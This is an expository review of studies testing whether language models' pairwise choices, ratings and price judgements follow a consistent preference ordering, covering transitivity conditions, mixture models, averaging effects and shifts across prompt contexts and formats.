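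In the four-task example, B beat C in 64% of answers, C beat D in 51.5% and B beat D in 55%. These shares satisfy the weak, moderate and mixture conditions. Strong transitivity requires B to beat D at least 64% of the time, but the nine-point shortfall isn't statistically significant.

### Two meanings of "random utility model"

In a random utility model, each option has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser picks the option with the higher utility. Papers differ on how the utilities may vary, so their claims about transitivity can appear contradictory.

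Chawla and colleagues use the term for models in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The probability of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their average utilities. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so these models satisfy strong transitivity. Bradley-Terry is one of these models.

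Wasson and colleagues use the term more generally and let the utilities vary together in any way. Each draw of the utilities puts the options in some order, so a general random utility model is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Such a model can violate even weak transitivity. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives the standard example of someone who draws one of the three orderings from the voting paradox at random for each choice. This person picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

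Some people seem to choose as if from a mixture of orderings. Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalysed the choices of 26 people between gambles and found that four violated weak transitivity even though a mixture fitted their choices. They doubt that such behaviour should be called rational, and compare it to that of a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. The good fit of a mixture therefore doesn't show that a single ordering explains the answers.

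Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model falls between the two meanings, because its noise is independent but can be larger for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. The Thurstonian model then predicts that the language model picks A over B 76% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 74%. This breaks strong transitivity, which requires the language model to pick A over C at least 76% of the time. Weak transitivity always holds in the Thurstonian model.

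Choices based on a single ordering can also break both the strong and the mixture conditions if mistakes are more common for some pairs than for others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who always prefers A to B and B to C, but who makes mistakes in 5% of choices between A and B or between B and C, and in 25% of choices between A and C. The mixture condition requires this person to pick A over C at least 90% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time.

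Weak transitivity is the fairest test of whether one ordering explains the answers, as long as mistakes occur less than half the time. Strong transitivity tests the much narrower claim that there is an ordering and all the options are equally noisy. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that many experiments have rejected strong transitivity for people.

### Early Llama models choosing between gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested weak transitivity and the mixture condition on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments with people. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7/24 chance of $5.00, the second an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on to an 11/24 chance of $4.00.

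Each set has 20 pairs, counting both orders. The researchers presented every pair in six formats, such as fractions or percentages, with ten random seeds. This produced 60,000 single-token answers across the ten models. They analysed each format separately but pooled the two orders, so each share was calculated from 20 answers.

The Bayes factor for each condition compares how probable the answers are if the condition holds with how probable they are if any choice probabilities are possible. A factor above 3.16 counted as substantial support for the condition, and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Only 11 of the 600 factors fell below 0.316, ten of them evidence against a mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

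These models are now several generations old, and the lack of violations isn't strong evidence that they had orderings. A model that always picks the gamble listed first will split evenly on every pair once the presentation orders are pooled, and even splits satisfy all the conditions. Even splits would also strongly support the mixture condition, because they are well within its limits. They would leave weak transitivity undecided, though, since small fluctuations around one half easily create cycles. The mixture condition had the highest Bayes factor in most of Song and colleagues' comparisons, especially for the base models. Real mixtures could explain this, but so could answers that had little to do with the gambles.

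### Does one model have several orderings?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether seven open-weight models satisfied strong transitivity when comparing jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Their test assumes no particular formula for the choice probabilities.

1. Rank the 50 items by average win share.
2. Take every three items in that order. Calculate how far the share for the first over the third falls below the larger of the other two shares, counting zero if it doesn't. Average these shortfalls over all 19,600 triples.
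3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's share from the difference between the two items' average win shares. It can have any shape, as long as it passes through one half at zero and never falls as the difference grows.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data. The p-value is the fraction of simulations with an average shortfall at least as large as the real one.

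The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts can't fully explain it.

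For the median combination of wording and order, the excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but trivial. The test also uses average win shares to approximate the underlying scores, which the paper justifies only for scores that are fairly close together, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

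The test by Chawla and colleagues rules out a single ordering with equal noise for every option. But a single ordering with more mistakes on some pairs than on others could produce the same violations, so the test doesn't support their broader conclusion that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the answers.

Their proposed explanation is a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. For each answer, the model draws ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, or otherwise follows the scores θ for that ordering:

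P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ))]

The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ), summarises the weights πₖ. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
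| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Human answers to the runaway car question had an effective number of 2.57. The most common human ordering, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first. The researchers also hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single set of Bradley-Terry scores.

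Better predictions are evidence that one set of scores is too simple, but the number of orderings is much less certain. Gemma 3 12B failed the strong transitivity test on all four tasks, yet the mixture model found only one ordering on three of them. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five, so the values close to 5 are doubtful. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings.

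A more basic problem is that every answer comes from a separate prompt, so we can't tell which answers came from the same draw. Haghtalab and colleagues' two groups of voters had identical pairwise shares but completely different sets of rankings. The fitted orderings therefore depend on the mixture model's assumptions as well as the answers. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to answers pooled across prompt wordings and option orders, so some of the orderings may only reflect differences between prompts.

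The orderings don't necessarily represent different values, either. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two orderings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

### Choosing the worse moral violation

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. One pair contrasted a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats with a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers took the acts from a set that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015 and arranged them in six blocks of seven, from the most to the least severe according to human ratings. They asked about every pair within a block, presenting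 the two acts in both orders. Testing each order separately gave 12 sets of choices per model, each with 21 pairs.

The researchers turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly. Besides weak transitivity, they tested a stricter "decisive" standard: for every pair, the model must choose the option ranked higher in a single ordering with a probability of at least 0.9. They also checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible orderings could reproduce the probabilities.

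| Model | Weak | Decisive | Mixture | Conditions met after averaging all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Weak and mixture |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Weak and mixture |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Weak and mixture |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Weak and mixture |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 | |

All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also satisfied weak transitivity. A single ordering therefore described the answers more successfully, although the models rarely followed it decisively.

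The 24 sets that failed weak transitivity make the models look less consistent than they were. A set fails if any of its 35 triples fails, but only 39 of the 2,100 triples (about 2%) appear in Wasson and colleagues' list of violations. If coin tosses had decided which act won each pair, about a quarter of the triples would have formed cycles.

But some of the apparent orderings may come from the position of the options. If a study always shows a set of options in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first option will seem to have a perfect ordering, which is just that sequence. Reversing the sequence will then reverse the ordering. Gemini's answers to the fifth block look like this. In one sequence it ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, and in the other these two swapped places. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and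 block, reversing the sequence changed the ranking or the list of violations. A set that passes the weak test in one sequence is therefore poor evidence of a preference about the acts.

### How averaging can create an ordering

Researchers often average answers over items and conditions before they look for an ordering. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the results looked much more orderly. Four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture condition, and all four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. Yet none of Gemini's 12 sets had satisfied the mixture condition before averaging.

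If the answers under each wording satisfy the mixture condition, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. But averaging can also make answers satisfy the condition when they didn't before. Suppose a model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A under one wording, and always makes the opposite choices under another. The answers form a cycle under each wording, but their average is an even split on every pair, which satisfies every condition.

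Averaging can create or destroy weak transitivity. In Wasson and colleagues' example, one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for A over B, B over C and A over C, which fits A ≻ B ≻ C. A second set has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits B ≻ C ≻ A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ordering did not match the ordering from any separate set. The paper says the same of GPT-5.2, but in its results GPT-5.2's averaged ordering matches the one from its fourth block exactly, in both orders.

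An averaged ordering can still fairly summarise a model's average behaviour, but it can't show that the model follows that ordering in any particular context. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both the two presentation orders and the blocks. Averaging over presentation orders reduces position bias, which is usually desirable, but averaging over blocks combines answers about different acts. Balancing the presentation orders within each block and then testing each block separately would be more informative.

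### Why do the two studies disagree about mixtures?

Chawla and colleagues present mixtures as a better explanation than a single ordering, but mixtures fitted fewer than a quarter of Wasson and colleagues' sets. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single set of Bradley-Terry scores, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture reproduces the probabilities exactly. The results are compatible because a mixture can predict better than a single set of scores without matching the probabilities exactly.

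Even with noise, every set of probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce satisfies the mixture condition. Tossing a fair coin is equivalent to drawing an ordering or its reverse with equal probability, and Bradley-Terry choices are also a mixture of orderings. If the real probabilities violate the condition, the model can only approximate them.

Wasson and colleagues' test allows no error beyond rounding, which is especially strict when choices are nearly unanimous. If a model picks A over B 99.9% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 99.8% of the time to pass. One of Llama 4's sets met the decisive standard but not the mixture condition, so a set with a clear ordering can fail this test.

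Whether a mixture of orderings fits the answers can depend on the temperature. Suppose the difference between a model's scores for the two answer tokens is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.62, which fit a mixture. At temperature 0.25, they are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.88, which do not. Temperature doesn't affect whether single-token answers satisfy weak or strong transitivity, because it never changes which probabilities are above one half or which is largest.

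Pooling is probably the most important difference between the studies. Chawla and colleagues pooled four wordings and two orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately with a single wording. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their own data, a mixture fitted four of the five models. Other differences may matter too. The studies had no models in common, two of Chawla and colleagues' four tasks were factual, and some of their models reasoned before answering. A direct comparison would apply the exact mixture test to groups of seven items from Chawla and colleagues' data, one wording and order at a time, and allow for sampling error.

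### Are people more consistent?

People's choices also form cycles, and economists have argued for decades about whether these are just noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to help settle the question, since people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. They infer that a person really prefers x to y if the person chooses x more often and, for every response time t, makes at least as many x choices as y choices within t. They assume nothing about the shape of the noise except that it averages to zero.

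They applied this method to two earlier experiments with lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 each. The average participant violated weak transitivity in 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Among cycles where the method could establish every preference, 19% and 14% were intransitive. A typical participant would repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then accept much worse odds for a much larger prize, returning to the first lottery.

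These rates are far above the 2% of triples in the moral choices, but they don't show that language models are more consistent than people. The human figures include longer cycles, come from a limited number of repeated choices, and involve lotteries that psychologists selected for studying intransitivity. The response-time method doesn't work for single-token answers, because a language model does roughly the same computation for a token whether the choice is easy or hard.

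### Larger menus and budgets

A good ordering should also predict choices among more than two options. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe two conditions for larger menus. An option that is a choice from a large menu should remain a choice when other options are removed, and an option that is a choice against each rival separately should also be a choice when all of them are available. In the four-task example, A beats each of the other tasks. If the model usually picked B from a list of all four, the pairwise ordering would fail to predict its choices, even though the pairwise answers contain no cycles.

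Economists have similar tests for shopping, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using them to evaluate language models. A model receives a budget and a list of prices and decides how much of each good to buy. If it buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the first. These revealed preferences can form chains. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if a chain leads from basket x to basket y, then x was not strictly cheaper than y at the prices the model faced when it bought y.

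For example, suppose apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four loaves. The prices then swap, and it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the model has revealed a preference for each basket over the other.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. A model that passes could therefore be maximising such a function, and no other test of the same choices can rule this out. When choices violate the axiom, an efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. The index is the largest fraction e that removes the contradictions when a choice reveals a preference only over baskets costing at most e times the amount spent. It is 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper and 0.8 in the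 shopping example.

Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budgets involving risk, time, food and sharing with others. That model is now very old, and the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A model can also score high without much deliberation. If it always spends half its money on each good, it will score 1, because this split maximizes a standard utility function. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning models a specialist role such as "economist" substantially reduced their compliance with the axiom.

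## Does the ordering survive a change of context or question format?

Wen's finding that a specialist role made models shop less consistently suggests that an ordering may hold for one prompt and fail for another. Prompts can differ in three ways. A change of surface form alters the wording, language or option labels but not the request. A change of context puts the same choice inside a different task, such as writing a news article. A change of format asks for a different kind of answer, such as a rating or a sum of money instead of a choice.

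### Rewording the question

According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' preferences stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages, when the capitalisation, phrasing or option labels changed, and when unrelated text came first. The fitted utilities are therefore unlikely to be a by-product of one phrasing. But none of these changes gave the model a different task to carry out, which is how most people use language models.

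### Putting the choice inside a task

Trhlik and colleagues ran two experiments on context with five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual.

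Each question appeared in five contexts. In four of them, the model had to state its choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The fifth, neutral context had no writing task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. With 105 pairs of countries, both option orders and 20 repeats in each context, this took 126,000 answers per model. The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, mostly from Mazeika and colleagues' list, and took another 122,500 answers per model. Across all models, the two experiments collected about 1.2 million answers.

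Context changed the rankings on matters of taste. In the neutral context, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries of the Global North an average of 2.7 positions higher than those of the Global South. In vlog scripts, the gap was only 0.7. All five models leaned further towards the South in vlogs, and further towards the North in the neutral context, than they did on average. On factual traits, the gap hardly changed with context. Kerche and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions and concluded that it favoured the Global North, but they used only the equivalent of the neutral context.

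To compare the effects of context and wording, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with slightly different instructions, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. They also varied the temperature.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

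The temperature figure is what chance alone would produce. The wording figure comes from a single, very light paraphrase, so it probably understates how much rewording can matter. Still, the effect of context isn't limited to the original instructions, because 31 of the 60 comparisons between contexts were significant under the new ones.

### Why did two tests give 37% and 77%?

Across all five models, a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test found significant differences in 37% of 300 comparisons. Each comparison covered one model, one trait and two contexts, with the 105 country pairs as strata. A Mann-Whitney test on the countries' ranks found significant shifts in 76.7% of country-trait combinations.

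Most of the gap comes from how the two figures are calculated. The first is the share of single comparisons between two contexts that were significant. The second is the share of country-trait combinations whose rank differs significantly between any two of the five contexts, which gives each combination ten chances to qualify. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rank test was significant in 35.6% of single comparisons, but 75.6% of combinations had at least one significant result. The stratified test gave 37% for the same model, so the two tests give similar results when calculated the same way. If one significant result per trait were also enough in the stratified test, all six traits would qualify.

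The tests also detect different changes, because in the stratified test shifts towards the first country in some pairs cancel out shifts towards the second country in others. Suppose the pairs list their countries alphabetically and Indonesia, eighth of the 15, becomes equally more popular against every other country. Indonesia comes first in seven of its pairs and second in the other seven, so its gains cancel out and the stratified test misses them, whereas the rank test would detect them easily.

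Before the stratified test, Trhlik and colleagues dropped every answer that flipped when the options swapped places, about 20% of the total. This removes much of the position bias, but it can also hide a change in how firm a preference is. Suppose Brazil beats Peru in both orders in 18 of 20 repeats in the neutral context but in only 4 of 20 in Reddit posts, and the other repeats flip. Once the flips are dropped, Brazil has won every remaining repeat in both contexts, so the preference looks equally firm. The rank test counts a flip as zero, so Brazil's lead would fall from 18 to 4. This matters for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because dropping flips left 92% of its repeats in the neutral context but only 72% in Reddit posts.

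Neither percentage measures the size of the shifts. When Llama-3.3-70B answered without reasoning, its answers flipped less often, which made smaller shifts easier to detect, and the stratified test found 41 significant comparisons instead of 22. But the difference in the North–South gap between the neutral and vlog contexts halved, from about two positions to one.

### Rankings and exchange rates

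The ordering of the 50 outcomes was more stable. The correlation between the rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, largely because nuclear war ranked near the bottom and major benefits near the top in every context. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and 21.9% of single comparisons showed a significant change. Outcomes about animals and human lives changed rank most often, and those about world events least often.

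Some of the local changes matter. When writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death, for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates were less stable than ranks. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1 in one context, and 3 and 0.6 in another, their exchange rate rises from 2 to 5, a 2.5-fold shift. Averaged over the five models, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest median shift, at 1.69-fold, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 3.68-fold.

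The 2.47 figure somewhat overstates the effect of context. Sampling error alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest, and a ratio becomes erratic when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. The checks on wording and temperature covered only the countries, so there is no baseline for how much exchange rates vary when the context stays the same. Quoting a model's exchange rate between two outcomes without saying which context it came from is still risky.

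### Improving one option

Ajayi and colleagues kept the question's wording and format fixed and changed the options. They used seven versions of each statement, ordered from worst to best, with one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in the middle. In one example, the middle version is a person being happy for ten minutes, the worst is "a faint flicker of contentment", and the best is the most intense happiness of the person's life.

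When models compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then had the models compare every rung with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should be at least as likely to choose a better rung over a given alternative as a worse one, but on average this held across all rungs in only 59.5% of cases. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose ordinary happiness over saving an alligator than to choose mild happiness, a lower rung, over saving it.

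This is a cycle only if the choice probability falls from above one half to below it. Ordinary happiness then ranks above mild happiness, mild happiness above the alligator, and the alligator above ordinary happiness. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity. The strict test counts both kinds of fall, so 40% is an upper limit on the share of cases with a majority cycle of this kind. Many of the falls must be fairly small, because the closest curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation on average.

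A model can also pass the test by always choosing the alternative, whatever the rung, because its curve is then flat and never falls. Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether choices clearly tended to follow the rungs, and the two tests often gave different results. The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
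|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning reduced reversals in five of the six models but made clear trends less common in all six. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest reversals and also the fewest clear trends, and its average curve was notably flat.

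Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherence grows with scale, but in the ladder study GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer reversals than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. One family of models isn't enough to show whether coherence grows with scale, especially as smaller models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones. The study is stronger evidence that a utility function can fit one list of outcomes well and still rank slightly better versions of them wrongly.

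### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of question format on 35 configurations, each one model with fixed settings. It used 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. The models rated each possible response alone on a six-step scale, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answer. They also filled in a 40-item questionnaire based on ten values described by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

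Ratings predicted choices fairly well. At the median, a model chose the response it had rated higher 73% of the time. Ties count as half a success in this figure, so agreement was higher where the ratings differed. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for the comparison. The relationship was positive in all of them, and ten also passed every check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the missing configurations were probably base models, which are trained only to continue text and often ignore instructions about how to answer.

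The researchers then used software to infer how each model ordered the ten values in each format. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and only 0.04 between the questionnaire and free text.

The low correlations for free text don't show that the models had different values when they wrote freely. The main scoring method found no value at all in 47% of the free answers, and other methods often disagreed with it about individual answers. The researchers required usable scores for at least 80% of the situations in each of the four sets, and none of the comparisons between value profiles met that requirement. The agreement between ratings and choices is more secure because it comes directly from the models' answers.

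In another test, the models chose between their own free answer and each of the prepared responses. In the median eligible configuration, the model picked its own answer in both orders at least 79% of the time. Its own answer may simply fit better because it was written for the situation. Even so, the top-ranked option in a derived ordering may rank well below what the model would have produced without a list.

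### Asking for a price

A price can show which of two options is better and by how much. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of what someone wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel, and asked what that person would pay. These answers are the models' judgements of someone else's preferences, but they allow a stricter version of the transitivity test.

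One type of question described two offers, each with a price, and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If Y(a, b) is the average answer for a move from offer a to offer b, consistent answers must add up along any path:

Y(a, c) = Y(a, b) + Y(b, c)

Suppose a person would pay $20 extra to move from hotel A to hotel B, and $40 extra to move from B to C. If asked directly about moving from A to C, they should say $60. An answer of $90 still fits the ordering C ≻ B ≻ A, but no set of dollar values for the three hotels can produce all three answers.

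In a second test, the researchers compared question formats. They asked for the most the person would pay for each item alone, calculated the difference between the two offers from those answers, and compared it with the direct answer. They collected 15 answers to each question. The table shows how often the two estimates differed significantly and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

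| Model | Path test: different | Path test: opposite | Format test: different | Format test: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 of 96 | 4 | 41 of 48 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 of 96 | 1 | 37 of 48 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 96 | 0 | 40 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 of 96 | 0 | 31 of 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 of 96 | 2 | 42 of 48 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 of 96 | 0 | 20 of 48 | 1 |

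The dollar amounts were often inconsistent, but clear reversals in which offer came out ahead were rare. Across the six models, there were 7 in 576 path comparisons (1.2%) and 19 in 288 format comparisons (6.6%), so a change of format was more likely to cause a reversal than an indirect path was.

Qwen had six significant path differences, about as many as chance would produce, but this doesn't show that it is the most consistent model, because noisy answers make real differences harder to detect. Qwen's hotel answers were the furthest from any single set of values. The best-fitting values were off by 45% of the typical hotel price for Qwen, compared with 19% for Gemini. For flights and apartments, they were off by between 2% and 6% for all six models.

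Both tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price. Someone with a fixed budget might violate this assumption without being irrational, which could explain some of the disagreement in the format test. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each type of question, so the results may not apply to other wordings.

### Which tasks do models choose?

Anthropic has measured task preferences in several of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the Claude 4 card, it offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and scored the tasks with the Elo system used to rank chess players. The model's strongest preference was to avoid harmful tasks, such as designing a deadly virus. It had a weaker preference for being free to write anything and only weakly preferred easier tasks. Topic and type of task made no measurable difference.

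Mythos 5's leaning towards creative tasks could mean that newer models have developed preferences between types of task, but the tasks and questions may also have changed since the Claude 4 card. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, which is a reason for caution.

An independent follow-up to the Claude 4 card tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the five tasks Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least, plus "do nothing" and "do anything you like". The models answered either in free text, where they could refuse, or in a structured format that forced a choice. Every task stayed on the same side of "do nothing" for both models and in both formats, but the distances between tasks changed considerably, partly because the models often refused to choose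 between two harmful tasks in free text, which left little data on how those tasks compared.

The follow-up also offered sequences of two tasks. Haiku ranked "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks. This may be consistent, because two tasks are more work than one, but it shows that a ranking of single tasks can't simply be extended to combinations.

### No stable ordering, or one for each context?

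These results could mean that language models have no stable ordering and that each prompt produces its own choices. They could also mean that a model has orderings that hold within a particular context, so that "Brazil ≻ Canada in a vlog" can be true even if "Brazil ≻ Canada" is not.

The country experiment supports the second reading. Vlogs moved all five models in the same direction, whereas we would expect haphazard shifts between contexts if the choices had no stable order. A more direct test compared Llama-3.3-70B's rankings on matters of taste. Their average correlation was about 0.98 between two wordings of the same context and about 0.92 between different contexts. An ordering from one context is therefore a better guide to a new wording of that context than to a different context. But both correlations are high, so much of the ordering remains when the context changes.

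The ladder study kept the context and format fixed, yet better rungs sometimes did worse. The path test also used a single type of question. The failures in both must therefore have other causes, such as noise, position bias or inconsistent valuations.

The second reading also risks becoming untestable. If every prompt counts as a separate context, each can have its own ordering, so any set of choices fits. To be testable, the claim needs contexts that the researcher defines in advance and orderings that predict answers to wordings not used to derive them. Averaging across contexts doesn't solve the problem, as Wasson and colleagues' averaged orderings showed.

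Even an ordering that passes this test may describe the kind of text being written more than the model. A model that picks Brazil in a vlog script may be predicting what a vlogger would say, and Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. The distinction matters for a claim about which country the model itself prefers, though not for predicting what it will write in the next vlog. Researchers could investigate by having the model write the script and then choose a country for some unrelated purpose in the same conversation. If the shift toward Brazil disappeared, it probably came from writing the script rather than from a change in the model's preferences.
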